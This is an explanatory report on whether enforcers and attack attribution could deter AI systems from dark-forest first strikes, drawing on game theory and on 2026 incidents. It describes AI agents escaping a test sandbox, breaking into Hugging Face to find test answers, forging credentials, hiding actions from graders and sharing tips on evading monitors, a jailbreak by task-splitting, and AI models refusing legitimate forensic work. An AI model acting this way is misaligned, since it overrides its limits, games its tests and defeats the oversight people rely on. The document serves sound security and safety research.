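# Human institutions, attack attribution and third-party retaliation as limits on AI first strikes

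## What does dark-forest reasoning assume, and what does an enforcer change?

Dark-forest reasoning is the argument that agents who cannot verify each other's intentions should destroy any rival they find. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 science fiction novel *The Dark Forest*, in which the agents are civilizations around different stars. Some writers on AI risk have since applied the argument to AI systems. They argue that a capable system that discovers another, and cannot tell what it will do, has reason to launch a first strike at once, meaning an attack intended to disable a rival before the rival can attack.

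The civilizations in the novel live in anarchy, which in political theory means that no authority can enforce rules on them. AI systems built by people are in a different position because developers run them, states govern the developers, and others may see what the systems do. Any of these could be an enforcer, which here means anyone outside the two parties who can punish an attacker.

Whether enforcers would in fact restrain an AI system is hard to test directly, because there is no known case of an AI system striking a rival out of fear. The evidence comes from formal models, law, experiments, and intrusions that AI agents carried out for other reasons in 2026. (An AI agent is an AI model that can take many steps and use tools without a person directing each one.)

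### The argument in the novel

Dark-forest reasoning begins with a graveyard conversation in the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015, English edition). The retired scientist Ye Wenjie suggests that a younger sociologist, Luo Ji, take up "cosmic sociology", and she gives him two axioms: "survival is the primary need of civilization", and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. She adds that he will also need two concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", but leaves without explaining either.

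1. A civilization puts its own survival above everything else.
2. Matter is finite and every civilization grows, so each may eventually take what another needs.
3. A civilization that finds another cannot tell whether it is peaceful. Friendly messages do not help, since a hostile civilization would send the same ones. Even a peaceful one might attack if it suspected the finder of planning an attack, and the finder cannot rule that out. This is the chain of suspicion.
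4. Waiting for better information is dangerous, because a weak civilization may become a strong one in less time than it takes to exchange messages with it. This is the technological explosion.
5. The finder should therefore destroy the other civilization immediately, and should keep its own location secret.

The two axioms do not imply this conclusion. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) rewrote the argument as a game and checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. According to Ou, peace can still last when both axioms hold if the two sides can verify each other's goodwill, if strikes nearly always fail, if the sides deal with each other so often that the threat of later reprisals deters both from attacking, or if an outside body punishes whoever attacks.

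That last case shows that dark-forest reasoning also assumes no one punishes the attacker. Neither the axioms nor Ye Wenjie's two extra concepts include this premise, so Ou has to add it as a separate condition.

Ou also calculated how much punishment would be enough to deter a strike. Suppose a strike succeeds with probability s, and a failed strike reveals the attacker, whose target then strikes back with the same chance of success. If an enforcer destroys attackers with a probability of at least s², waiting is better than striking, even for a civilization that is certain the other side is about to attack. The attacker risks (1 − s)s from the return strike and s² from the enforcer, which add up to s, the highest risk it could face by waiting. The enforcer therefore has to destroy one attacker in four if strikes succeed half the time, and 81 in 100 if they succeed nine times in ten.

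Ye Wenjie tells Luo Ji that a civilization can be treated as a point because the disorder inside it can't be seen from interstellar distances. This simplification fails for an AI system, because the people and institutions around it are close by and some of them can access its internals.

### The Hobbesian trap

Steps 3 and 5 have a long history outside fiction. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people attack one another for gain, safety and reputation. The Hobbesian trap concerns safety, with each side attacking because it fears the other will, although both would prefer peace. Hobbes thought people could escape by setting up a sovereign over themselves. Ou points out that Liu's civilizations cannot do this, because they can neither trust each other's promises nor communicate quickly enough to build an institution.

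The best-known modern account is by the economist Thomas Schelling, writing about nuclear war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines the idea that fear of attack feeds on itself. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

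In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) concluded that such fears need not multiply between two parties who calculate. He supposed that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 0.2 for both, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and thinking about the other's fears changes nothing. If the chance is 0.8, choosing peace is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War becomes certain once the chance passes 0.5. Below that, the danger is no greater than the original chance of a mistaken or irrational attack.

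Fear does build up gradually in two other cases that Schelling describes. In one, both people are nervous, and each person's visible fright makes the other more likely to shoot. The other case can trap even a calm player who depends on an imperfect warning system. The system sometimes confuses planes with seagulls, and reducing missed attacks increases false alarms. A side that expects an attack will accept more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to its opponent, who may then do the same. Automated defenses on computer networks face a similar trade-off, so an AI agent running them could be caught in this spiral without anything resembling panic.

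Schelling's all-or-nothing result also depends on both sides knowing the chance of an irrational attack. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) dropped that assumption, and in their model fear can spread through a whole population. To illustrate how, suppose a side loses 10 if it holds back while the other attacks, and gains 1 if it catches a peaceful opponent off guard. Attacking also brings a separate loss of between 0 and 9, and each side knows only its own figure.

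A side whose cost is below 1 will attack whatever the other does. Only one side in nine has a cost this low, but the chance of meeting one is enough to make a side with a cost between 1 and 2 attack as a precaution. That leads sides with a cost between 2 and 3 to attack too, and the process continues until everyone attacks. If costs run up to 18 instead, some sides would never attack, and the process stops early, with one side in nine attacking.

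An enforcer can interrupt this process at its start. In the first version of the example, if everyone faces an additional expected punishment of 1 for attacking, nobody is left who would attack whatever the other side did. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but not the only one, since two sides already convinced of each other's hostility would still attack.

Talk can help too. Baliga and Sjöström show that if sides that attack regardless are rare enough, exchanging messages that don't themselves change the payoffs can nearly eliminate the trap. This requires that the parties can talk, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that alien civilizations cannot, because words get their meaning from use in a shared context and two civilizations that only trade signals across space have no such context. Fear would then push both toward the risk-dominant strategy, the safer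 choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do, which in their game is to attack first.

They are careful about how far to take this, and remark that a recommendation to strike first "might be premature", as Dam (2026) notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a comparison of sixteen treatments of the question. Their game, which they took from the Cold War, has only two players, as Dam also notes, so it has no enforcer. The point about language is weaker for AI systems because developers train them largely on the same human languages, though a shared language does not make a statement of peaceful intent true.

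The simulation in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) suggests that good intentions do not reliably prevent first strikes. Selfish civilizations in the model fought constantly. Civilizations that preferred not to destroy others also sometimes struck first when a rival was growing and they could not tell what it would want later. The model favors the attacker by assuming that a stronger civilization always destroys a weaker one it attacks, and that no civilization treats retaliation as a reason in itself to attack.

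### The argument applied to AI systems

A writer using the name A. Nobody applies dark-forest reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post. A. Nobody argues that an AGI pursuing almost any task would do best to eliminate potential challengers before they could act, even if no one had programmed it to preserve itself. Agreements between such systems would be unstable because either could betray the other. A single system that attacked on principle would force the rest to do the same, even if 99% preferred to cooperate. The attack would be sudden and total, and researchers would mistake it for an unexplained technical failure.

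The claim about the single bad actor does not hold in general. In Ou's model, striking is the better choice only if the chance of being struck is above roughly 1 − s, where s is the chance that a strike succeeds. If one system in a hundred is hostile and strikes succeed nine times in ten, the chance of being struck when all the others hold back is at most 0.01, well below the threshold of about 0.1. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by abandoning it alone. With that share of hostile systems, A. Nobody's conclusion follows only if strikes succeed more than 99 times in 100, and the essay does assume something close to that. But restraint can be an equilibrium and still be the riskier choice. With so few hostile systems, once strikes succeed about half the time, striking is the safer choice in Ou's model for a player with no idea what the other will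 do.

The AGI in A. Nobody's essay hides what it has done partly because humans who understood its power might shut it down. A. Nobody therefore accepts that enforcers exist but assumes that they will misread the evidence. The argument depends on whether investigators would make that mistake, a practical question that Liu's civilizations never have to face.

### Weighing a strike against punishment

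A simple inequality shows where an enforcer enters the calculation. It is an illustration, and none of the works above contains it. Striking first pays when

**s · r · L > q · c · P**

On the left, r is the chance that the rival would otherwise strike, L is the loss if it does, and s is the chance that the first strike disables the rival. Their product is the loss that the attacker can expect to avoid.

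The right side is the expected punishment, where q is the chance of attribution, c is the chance of punishment once attribution has succeeded, and P is the loss from that punishment. Attribution means identifying both the system that attacked and its principal, the person, company or state that the system acts for and that can change it or switch it off. In the dark forest the right side is zero, so even a small risk from the rival justifies an attack. Deterrence means making the right side larger than the left, so that an attacker expects to lose more than it gains.

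If r = 0.3, L = 100 and s = 0.9, the strike avoids an expected loss of 27. With c = 0.5 and P = 100, the expected punishment is 30 if investigators can trace six attacks in ten (q = 0.6), so striking leaves the attacker worse off. If they can trace only five in ten, the expected punishment falls to 25 and the attacker gains by striking.

This treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but the rival faces the same enforcers and makes the same calculation. If the prospect of punishment also restrains the rival and r falls to 0.1, the gain from striking drops to 9. Then q = 0.2 is enough to deter a strike, because the expected punishment is 10. A higher r has the opposite effect, as the table shows for the same values of s, L, c and P.

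| Chance that the rival would strike (r) | Expected loss avoided by striking | Attribution (q) at which punishment equals it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 54 | None: certain attribution gives only 50 |

Investigators who trace one attack in five can thus keep the peace between two systems that already expect restraint from each other, but they make no difference if each system puts the chance of attack at 0.3. When the expected danger is high enough, better attribution does not help, and only more certain or heavier punishment would.

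The inequality leaves out several factors, some of which raise the q needed to cancel the gain from striking, while others lower it. An attacker may also hope to gain other things, such as a rival's computing power or customers. If these were worth 10 in the example, q would have to reach 0.74 instead of 0.54. Retaliation, meaning harm done to an attacker in response to its attack, can come from the victim or from someone else, and the victim's retaliation lowers the required q. If a rival that survives the strike is certain to hit back and inflict the full loss of 100, striking leaves an expected loss of 10, against 30 for waiting. The gain then shrinks from 27 to 20, and q = 0.4 is enough to cancel it.

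The calculation also leaves out time. Punishment may arrive months after the attack, which weakens its effect on an agent that gives less weight to later losses. A rival that poses little danger today may also pose much more next year, as in the technological explosion that dark-forest reasoning assumes. The agent could then see a strike as its last chance, even if the strike looks unprofitable on present figures.

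P is also uncertain, because shutdown or retraining deters an AI system only if avoiding it matters to the system's choices. Enforcers can also incapacitate an attacker, which prevents further attacks by removing its ability to act, regardless of its goals.

### Principals, states and onlookers

Principals are the enforcers closest to the attacker. A developer can usually inspect the system's records, restrict what it can reach, retrain it or turn it off, and needs no court order. But a principal may have ordered the attack or may profit from it.

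States mostly act against an AI system indirectly, by punishing its principal, the company or state behind it. A government can fine or prosecute a company, and it can retaliate against another state that it holds responsible. This restrains the AI system only if the system takes its principal's losses into account, or if the principal controls the system more tightly to avoid them. Indirect punishment also depends heavily on identifying the right party. Someone may stage a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's, and lead the enforcer to punish an innocent principal.

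An onlooker is a third party, human or AI, that was not attacked but could respond. It might be another company, an allied government, or an AI system that expects to be the next target. Ou calculates that each additional ally of the victim lowers the attacker's expected payoff, and that with enough allies, waiting is better than attacking whatever the other side does. The attacker may not know who the onlookers are, and Dam's argument allows for this, as does Jebari and Asker's *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). Victims, principals and onlookers can act as enforcers only if they are still able to act after the attack, and a decisive strike is one that leaves none of them able to respond.

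## Can an attack by an AI system be traced to its source?

Investigators traced two large episodes of unauthorized activity by AI agents in 2026 to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's own evidence helped settle who was responsible. In May and June, agents turned a dormant German website into a message board. Outside researchers identified them partly because about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Neither episode was the harder case for investigators, in which an AI system hides its origin and its principal keeps quiet.

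### Machine, system and principal

The inequality above treats the chance of attribution as a single number, q. In practice, investigators have to answer three questions:

1. Which machine did the attack come from?
2. Which AI system was controlling that machine? This can mean a model, or one particular running copy of it.
3. Which principal was the system acting for?

Tracing an attack to a machine may not show who launched it, because attackers often work through computers they have broken into, and the machine's owner may be another victim. Identifying the model may not show who was using it, since it may have many thousands of customers. Even if investigators identify the system's principal, they may not know whether the principal ordered the attack or is a developer who has no idea that it happened.

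How far investigators need to trace an attack depends on how they want to respond. A company under attack can block a machine without knowing who controls it. Retraining or shutting down the AI system requires finding it, and a fine or a lawsuit requires finding its principal.

Each step adds to the chance of failure. If investigators find the machine in 80% of cases, the system in 80% of those, and the principal in 80% of the cases where they find the system, they complete the chain only 51% of the time. That is less than the 54% needed to deter a strike in the earlier example with r = 0.3. However, investigators can sometimes skip steps, most obviously when a developer checks its own records and admits that the attacker was one of its systems.

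### Clues that become weaker

To identify human hackers, investigators examine the servers, internet addresses and accounts behind an attack, and look for stolen passwords or keys that turn up in more than one place. They also compare the attackers' software, working hours and language with those of known groups, and consider who had a motive. Most of these clues are less useful when an AI agent carries out the attack.

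Human groups tend to reuse servers because setting up new ones takes effort, and this reuse lets analysts connect one attack with another. An AI agent can continually set up and abandon servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker that worked through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments) and kept moving its control channels between public services.

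Investigators can also identify a group by its software, if the group writes its own. But the hackers described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the group's own development work went mainly into connecting those tools to the AI.

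Analysts have often treated a highly skilled attack as a sign that a state was involved. That inference is now weaker, because AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals, according to an Anthropic threat report that CyberScoop covered in September 2026.

Language is easy to disguise. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were very likely from Russia. The operators wrote their instructions in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English, with no linguistic trace of the operators' origin. The comments alone would have given a reader little evidence of their source, but OpenAI could see the Russian instructions.

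If an AI system attacked out of fear, investigators could rule out very few suspects by motive, because every system that the victim might one day threaten would have the same motive.

Stolen credentials are more reliable evidence. A password or digital key is specific enough to link two investigations, regardless of who stole it, as happened in the Hugging Face case. It does not identify the thief on its own, because agents can pass credentials to one another or leave them where anyone can copy them.

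AI agents also leave traces that people usually don't. Anthropic took sustained rates of several operations per second as proof that an AI model, rather than a person typing instructions, was doing most of the work. Claude also kept structured notes throughout the espionage campaign, listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and how far each attack had progressed. Such traces can show that an AI system was involved, and sometimes which model, but they reveal little about who it was acting for, because a model tends to behave similarly for every customer.

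### The model provider's records

The company that runs a model holds the most useful new evidence. A victim sees only what reaches its own network, but an AI agent has to call its model at every step. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can record the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and the account that paid for its use.

Anthropic used such records to trace the espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The operators had told Claude that they were testing defenses for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They had also divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This worked for a while, but Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

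Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and contacted victims and authorities. The hackers had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People had chosen the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

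The records therefore showed which AI system was involved and how people and AI had divided the work. They are less conclusive about who ordered the campaign. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence for the link to the state, so outsiders cannot check it. Investigators may trace an account to a payment method or an internet address, but a capable government can disguise both.

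Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. In Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said of the campaign that this was "only one model" and that others were probably being abused in the same way. If an attacker spread its work across several providers, each would see only part of it.

An attacker that ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers would leave no records with a provider, and its instructions would stay private. Hugging Face protected data in the same way when it analyzed the July intrusion. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on its own computers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house.

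AI providers have continued to trace attacks since GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and one in which a group of Chinese undergraduates produced tools for break-ins. A provider can therefore sometimes describe the people behind an attack quite precisely. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malicious software aimed at Ukraine.

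In all of these cases an outsider had misused the technology, and the provider had little reason to protect them. When the provider's own system attacks on its own initiative, the provider is also the principal. It has the best evidence but may have to pay for the damage, so it may have a reason to withhold that evidence.

The records may also become less informative. Investigators learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI found the reasoning of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's.

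### Identifiers and false flags

Another approach is to label agents in advance. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that anyone dealing with the system can look up. One purpose is to help investigators work out whom to investigate after an incident.

Identifiers would help most with systems that cause harm by accident. An agent planning an attack could leave its identifier out, so websites and other services would have to turn away agents that lacked one. The attacker could also copy another agent's identifier. To prevent this, each identifier would need a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

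Events inside OpenAI show how both safeguards can fail. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident explains that many of its research agents used the same credential for an internal software library, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads in early July. On July 13, agents stole the key that the library used to sign digital passes and used it to forge an administrator's pass, which the library accepted.

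Using someone else's identity also points investigators toward the wrong party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. They launched the attack from an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Investigators who traced the attack only as far as the machine or the account would have blamed the wrong people. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to frame them, but a system staging a false-flag attack could use the same methods.

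Provider records make a false flag harder to sustain, because a thorough one would require planting false entries in the innocent developer's logs. These records help only if others believe the developer, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company's denial is true unless someone independent can inspect its logs.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Agents being tested escaped their isolated environment onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, apparently to find the answers. They shared their progress on an improvised message board. Outside investigators looked at roughly 1,200 agents and found none that had alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The two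 companies therefore had to work out what had happened from the traces the agents left.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | AI agents break into its systems | Is unaware that the agents are its own |
| July 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent; does not know which model | Learns of the intrusion from the disclosure |
| July 17 | Receives an inquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
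| July 19 | | Receives an alert about its own research systems, links it to ExploitGym and begins stopping the test; sees no connection to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and has seen the same storage account and an OpenAI hostname | Finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents used, and contacts Hugging Face |
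| July 21 | | Publicly names its models as the attackers |

By July 16 Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the attacker had done. Its staff had used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of days. They might have finished even sooner if the first AI models they tried had not refused much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that these were Anthropic's models and that their safety rules led to the refusals because the work involved real attack commands.

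Much of the detail about the attack came from the agents' logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from the Modal customer's application and matched them against its own. Hugging Face published the resulting reconstruction on July 27, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from July 9, when the agents were still preparing, to July 13.

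In the first few days, Hugging Face had found the machine and recognized that an AI agent was controlling it, but it had not identified the model or the principal. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions, but both were wrong.

The connection was found during an investigation into other activity. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment, where agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the investigation turned up an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping stolen credentials and other files, and some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face.

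OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI learned from this reply that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because files in the storage account were publicly accessible and someone else could have copied them. But Hugging Face had independently found the same account while investigating from the other end of the attack. It had also found the hostname, or network name, of the software library that OpenAI ran for its research agents, which an outsider would have had little reason to know. OpenAI could then use its internal records to determine which models had done what.

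OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had recognized the hostname as OpenAI's before the two companies spoke. If Hugging Face had not, the attribution depended heavily on luck, because the agents that set off the alarm on July 19 were not attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had also received earlier warnings about agents misusing its systems but had not linked those warnings to an attack on anyone else.

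The two companies matched the attack to its source nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Identifying the models took a little longer. In a July 21 statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, OpenAI blamed "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to the later technical report, there were two models, and the unreleased one carried out most of the attack.

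Clearing innocent parties also took time. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test. This was a good clue to the motive, but it could also have cast suspicion on ExploitGym's maintainers. They had taken no part in running OpenAI's test, and Hugging Face corrected its account of their role on July 30, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The day before, Hugging Face had clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Both corrections came after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, when there was no longer pressure to find a culprit.

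Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They examined the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and 13, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of their review. The explanation of how the companies made the match therefore comes only from OpenAI and Hugging Face. It is more credible because Hugging Face, as the victim, had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI.

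The case also bears on A. Nobody's prediction that people would mistake an attack by an AI system for an unexplained technical failure. Hugging Face avoided this mistake and, within days, correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI did worse, as its staff were asking on July 17 whether they were among the victims.

### How outside researchers traced the agents on DSEWiki

In late May 2026, AI agents began exchanging answers to timed tests on DSEWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. A moderator noticed the agents' edits on June 2 and removed them as spam. The agents returned in greater numbers and made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. They stopped on June 22, apart from a brief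 return in early July.

This was trespass, not an attack on a rival, but it shows how attribution can work when the developer volunteers no evidence. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who traced the agents, had no connection with the site. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they wondered whether other AI agents had left traces on the internet. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of websites such agents might be able to write to, and then searched those. They found DSEWiki in late August, about three months after the first posts there, and published their findings on September 4.

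Three kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI:

- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Azure has many other customers, so this helped to locate the machines but did not show who had rented them.
- The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
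- The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

The names are the easiest evidence to fake, even though they look like the best evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the names, an investigator sees a 30% chance that the agents belong to OpenAI, a 5% chance that someone is framing OpenAI, and a 65% chance that they belong to anyone else. Suppose also that OpenAI's agents would choose such names half the time, someone framing the company would always choose them, and anyone else never would. After seeing the names, the investigator should rule out everyone else, raise the chance that the agents belong to OpenAI from 30% to 75%, and raise the chance that someone is framing the company from 5% to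 25%.

The timing of the shutdown is harder to fake because an impostor would have had to simulate the visits and then stop them at the right moment. If that pattern is ten times as likely with real OpenAI agents as with an impostor, the chance of a false flag falls to about 3%.

At first, an OpenAI spokesperson would not tell TechCrunch whether the agents belonged to the company (*Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. By then, the outside evidence was already strong, so the confirmation mostly just removed the remaining doubt.

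Once the researchers published the names and messages, others could search for the same patterns elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who found more sites, including a researcher who had his or her own AI agent look for odd names and repeated phrases. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more sites within days. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Von Arx's group soon counted 23 sites with credible finds, but Von Arx cautioned, "We have no idea how much is out there."

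That uncertainty affects any estimate of q. The public knows about the cases that someone noticed and traced, so the rate of successful tracing is higher among known cases than among all cases. The DSEWiki moderator saw the agents' posts within days and had no reason to think they were anything but spam. If nobody had investigated, there would be no record of the incident.

### If the agents had hidden, or OpenAI had stayed silent

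The three cases with the fullest public accounts differ in whether the attacker concealed where it came from and in whether the developer helped.

| | Developer supplied evidence | Developer stayed silent at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin left visible** | Hugging Face: nine days from the first break-in to the match | DSEWiki: about three months from the first posts to discovery |
| **Origin concealed** | GTG-1002: ten days to map the operation after Anthropic noticed it | No case |

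The empty cell may mean that no such attack has happened, or that nobody has traced one. A first strike would most likely belong in this cell too, because a system that attacked a rival out of fear would have good reason to hide its role from anyone who might punish it, and so would a principal who had ordered the attack.

OpenAI's agents made some effort to hide, mostly from the software that graded their tests. They tried to erase signs of how they had obtained answers, and found a way to appear to run one command while running another. OpenAI found that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors read, and it found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents on DSEWiki also exchanged tips on avoiding human monitors, though many of them posted under OpenAI's name.

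The failure of these attempts is weak evidence of what a more careful system could do, because the agents were not mainly trying to hide from outside investigators. They may also have come close to having the tools to do so. The 956 secrets that agents read from an OpenAI storage service on July 19 included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but an agent trying to destroy the provider's evidence would have had an obvious use for them.

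If the agents had used a fresh storage account for each step and kept OpenAI's hostname out of their traffic, Hugging Face would still have had the logs from the Modal customer's application. It would also have known which datasets the agents targeted, and those suggested that somebody was running ExploitGym. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and police could have sought records from the companies whose services the agents had passed through. Those records might eventually have led to OpenAI, but probably not within nine days.

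If OpenAI had recognized its agents and stayed silent, the hostname could still have linked the attack to the company. Hugging Face would then have had grounds to accuse OpenAI, but would have struggled to establish which models were involved or whether anyone had ordered the attack, because that information was in OpenAI's records. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the outside reviewers' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion".

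With both changes, investigators would have had neither the hostname nor OpenAI's account of events. They might have known only that the attacker was autonomous, what its motive probably was, and which organizations could build such a system. That would be enough to suspect those organizations, and perhaps to demand their logs, but not to punish any one of them with confidence.

Hugging Face also survived the attack with its logs intact and its staff able to study them. The agents were looking for test answers and had no need to disable the company. An attacker launching a first strike would aim to disable its victim, and could destroy much of the victim's evidence. Investigators would then depend on records held by the attacker's developer and by companies whose services the attacker had used.

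## How does doubt about the culprit affect deterrence?

When investigators can only narrow an attack down to a few suspects, an enforcer may punish nobody for fear of punishing the wrong one. Doubt also means that if one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others look less guilty and can attack at less risk. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model of this second effect, for cyberattacks between states rather than for AI systems.

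### How the model works

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about the attack, such as the servers it came from and the style of the code. The signal can mislead in three ways:

- A false alarm suggests an attack when there was none. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. It was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
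- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its nuclear centrifuges.
- In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

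Each attacker gains something from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party, but gets y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one, which is a loss because y is less than 1. Retaliation is worthwhile only if the defender's confidence that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.4, for example, the defender must be more than 60% confident.

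With two suspects, A and B, the defender's confidence that A is guilty after a given signal is

**p(A) · e(A) / [p(A) · e(A) + p(B) · e(B) + f]**

Here p is the prior chance that a suspect attacks, e is the chance that its attack would produce this signal, and f is the chance of a false alarm that looks the same. The technical evidence determines e, but confidence in the suspect's guilt also depends on p. The same evidence can therefore justify retaliation one year and not the next if p has changed.

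### An example with two suspects

Suppose that A and B never both attack and that there are no false alarms. The signal points to the true culprit 70% of the time and to the other suspect 30% of the time. The defender retaliates only if it is more than 60% confident of who attacked.

| | Each attacks with chance 0.2 | B's chance rises to 0.6 | A's chance then rises to 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in A's guilt when the signal names A | 70% | 44% | Just under 60% |
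| Confidence in B's guilt when the signal names B | 70% | 88% | 79% |
| Chance that the defender punishes A after A attacks | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of an attack by either | 40% | 80% | 98% |

At first, when a signal points to A, the probability that A is guilty is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.06) = 0.70, and the defender retaliates. When B's attack rate rises to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 0.44, and the defender does not retaliate, even though neither A's behavior nor the quality of the evidence has changed. If only the fear of punishment was holding A back, A can now almost double its attack rate before the defender would again have grounds to retaliate.

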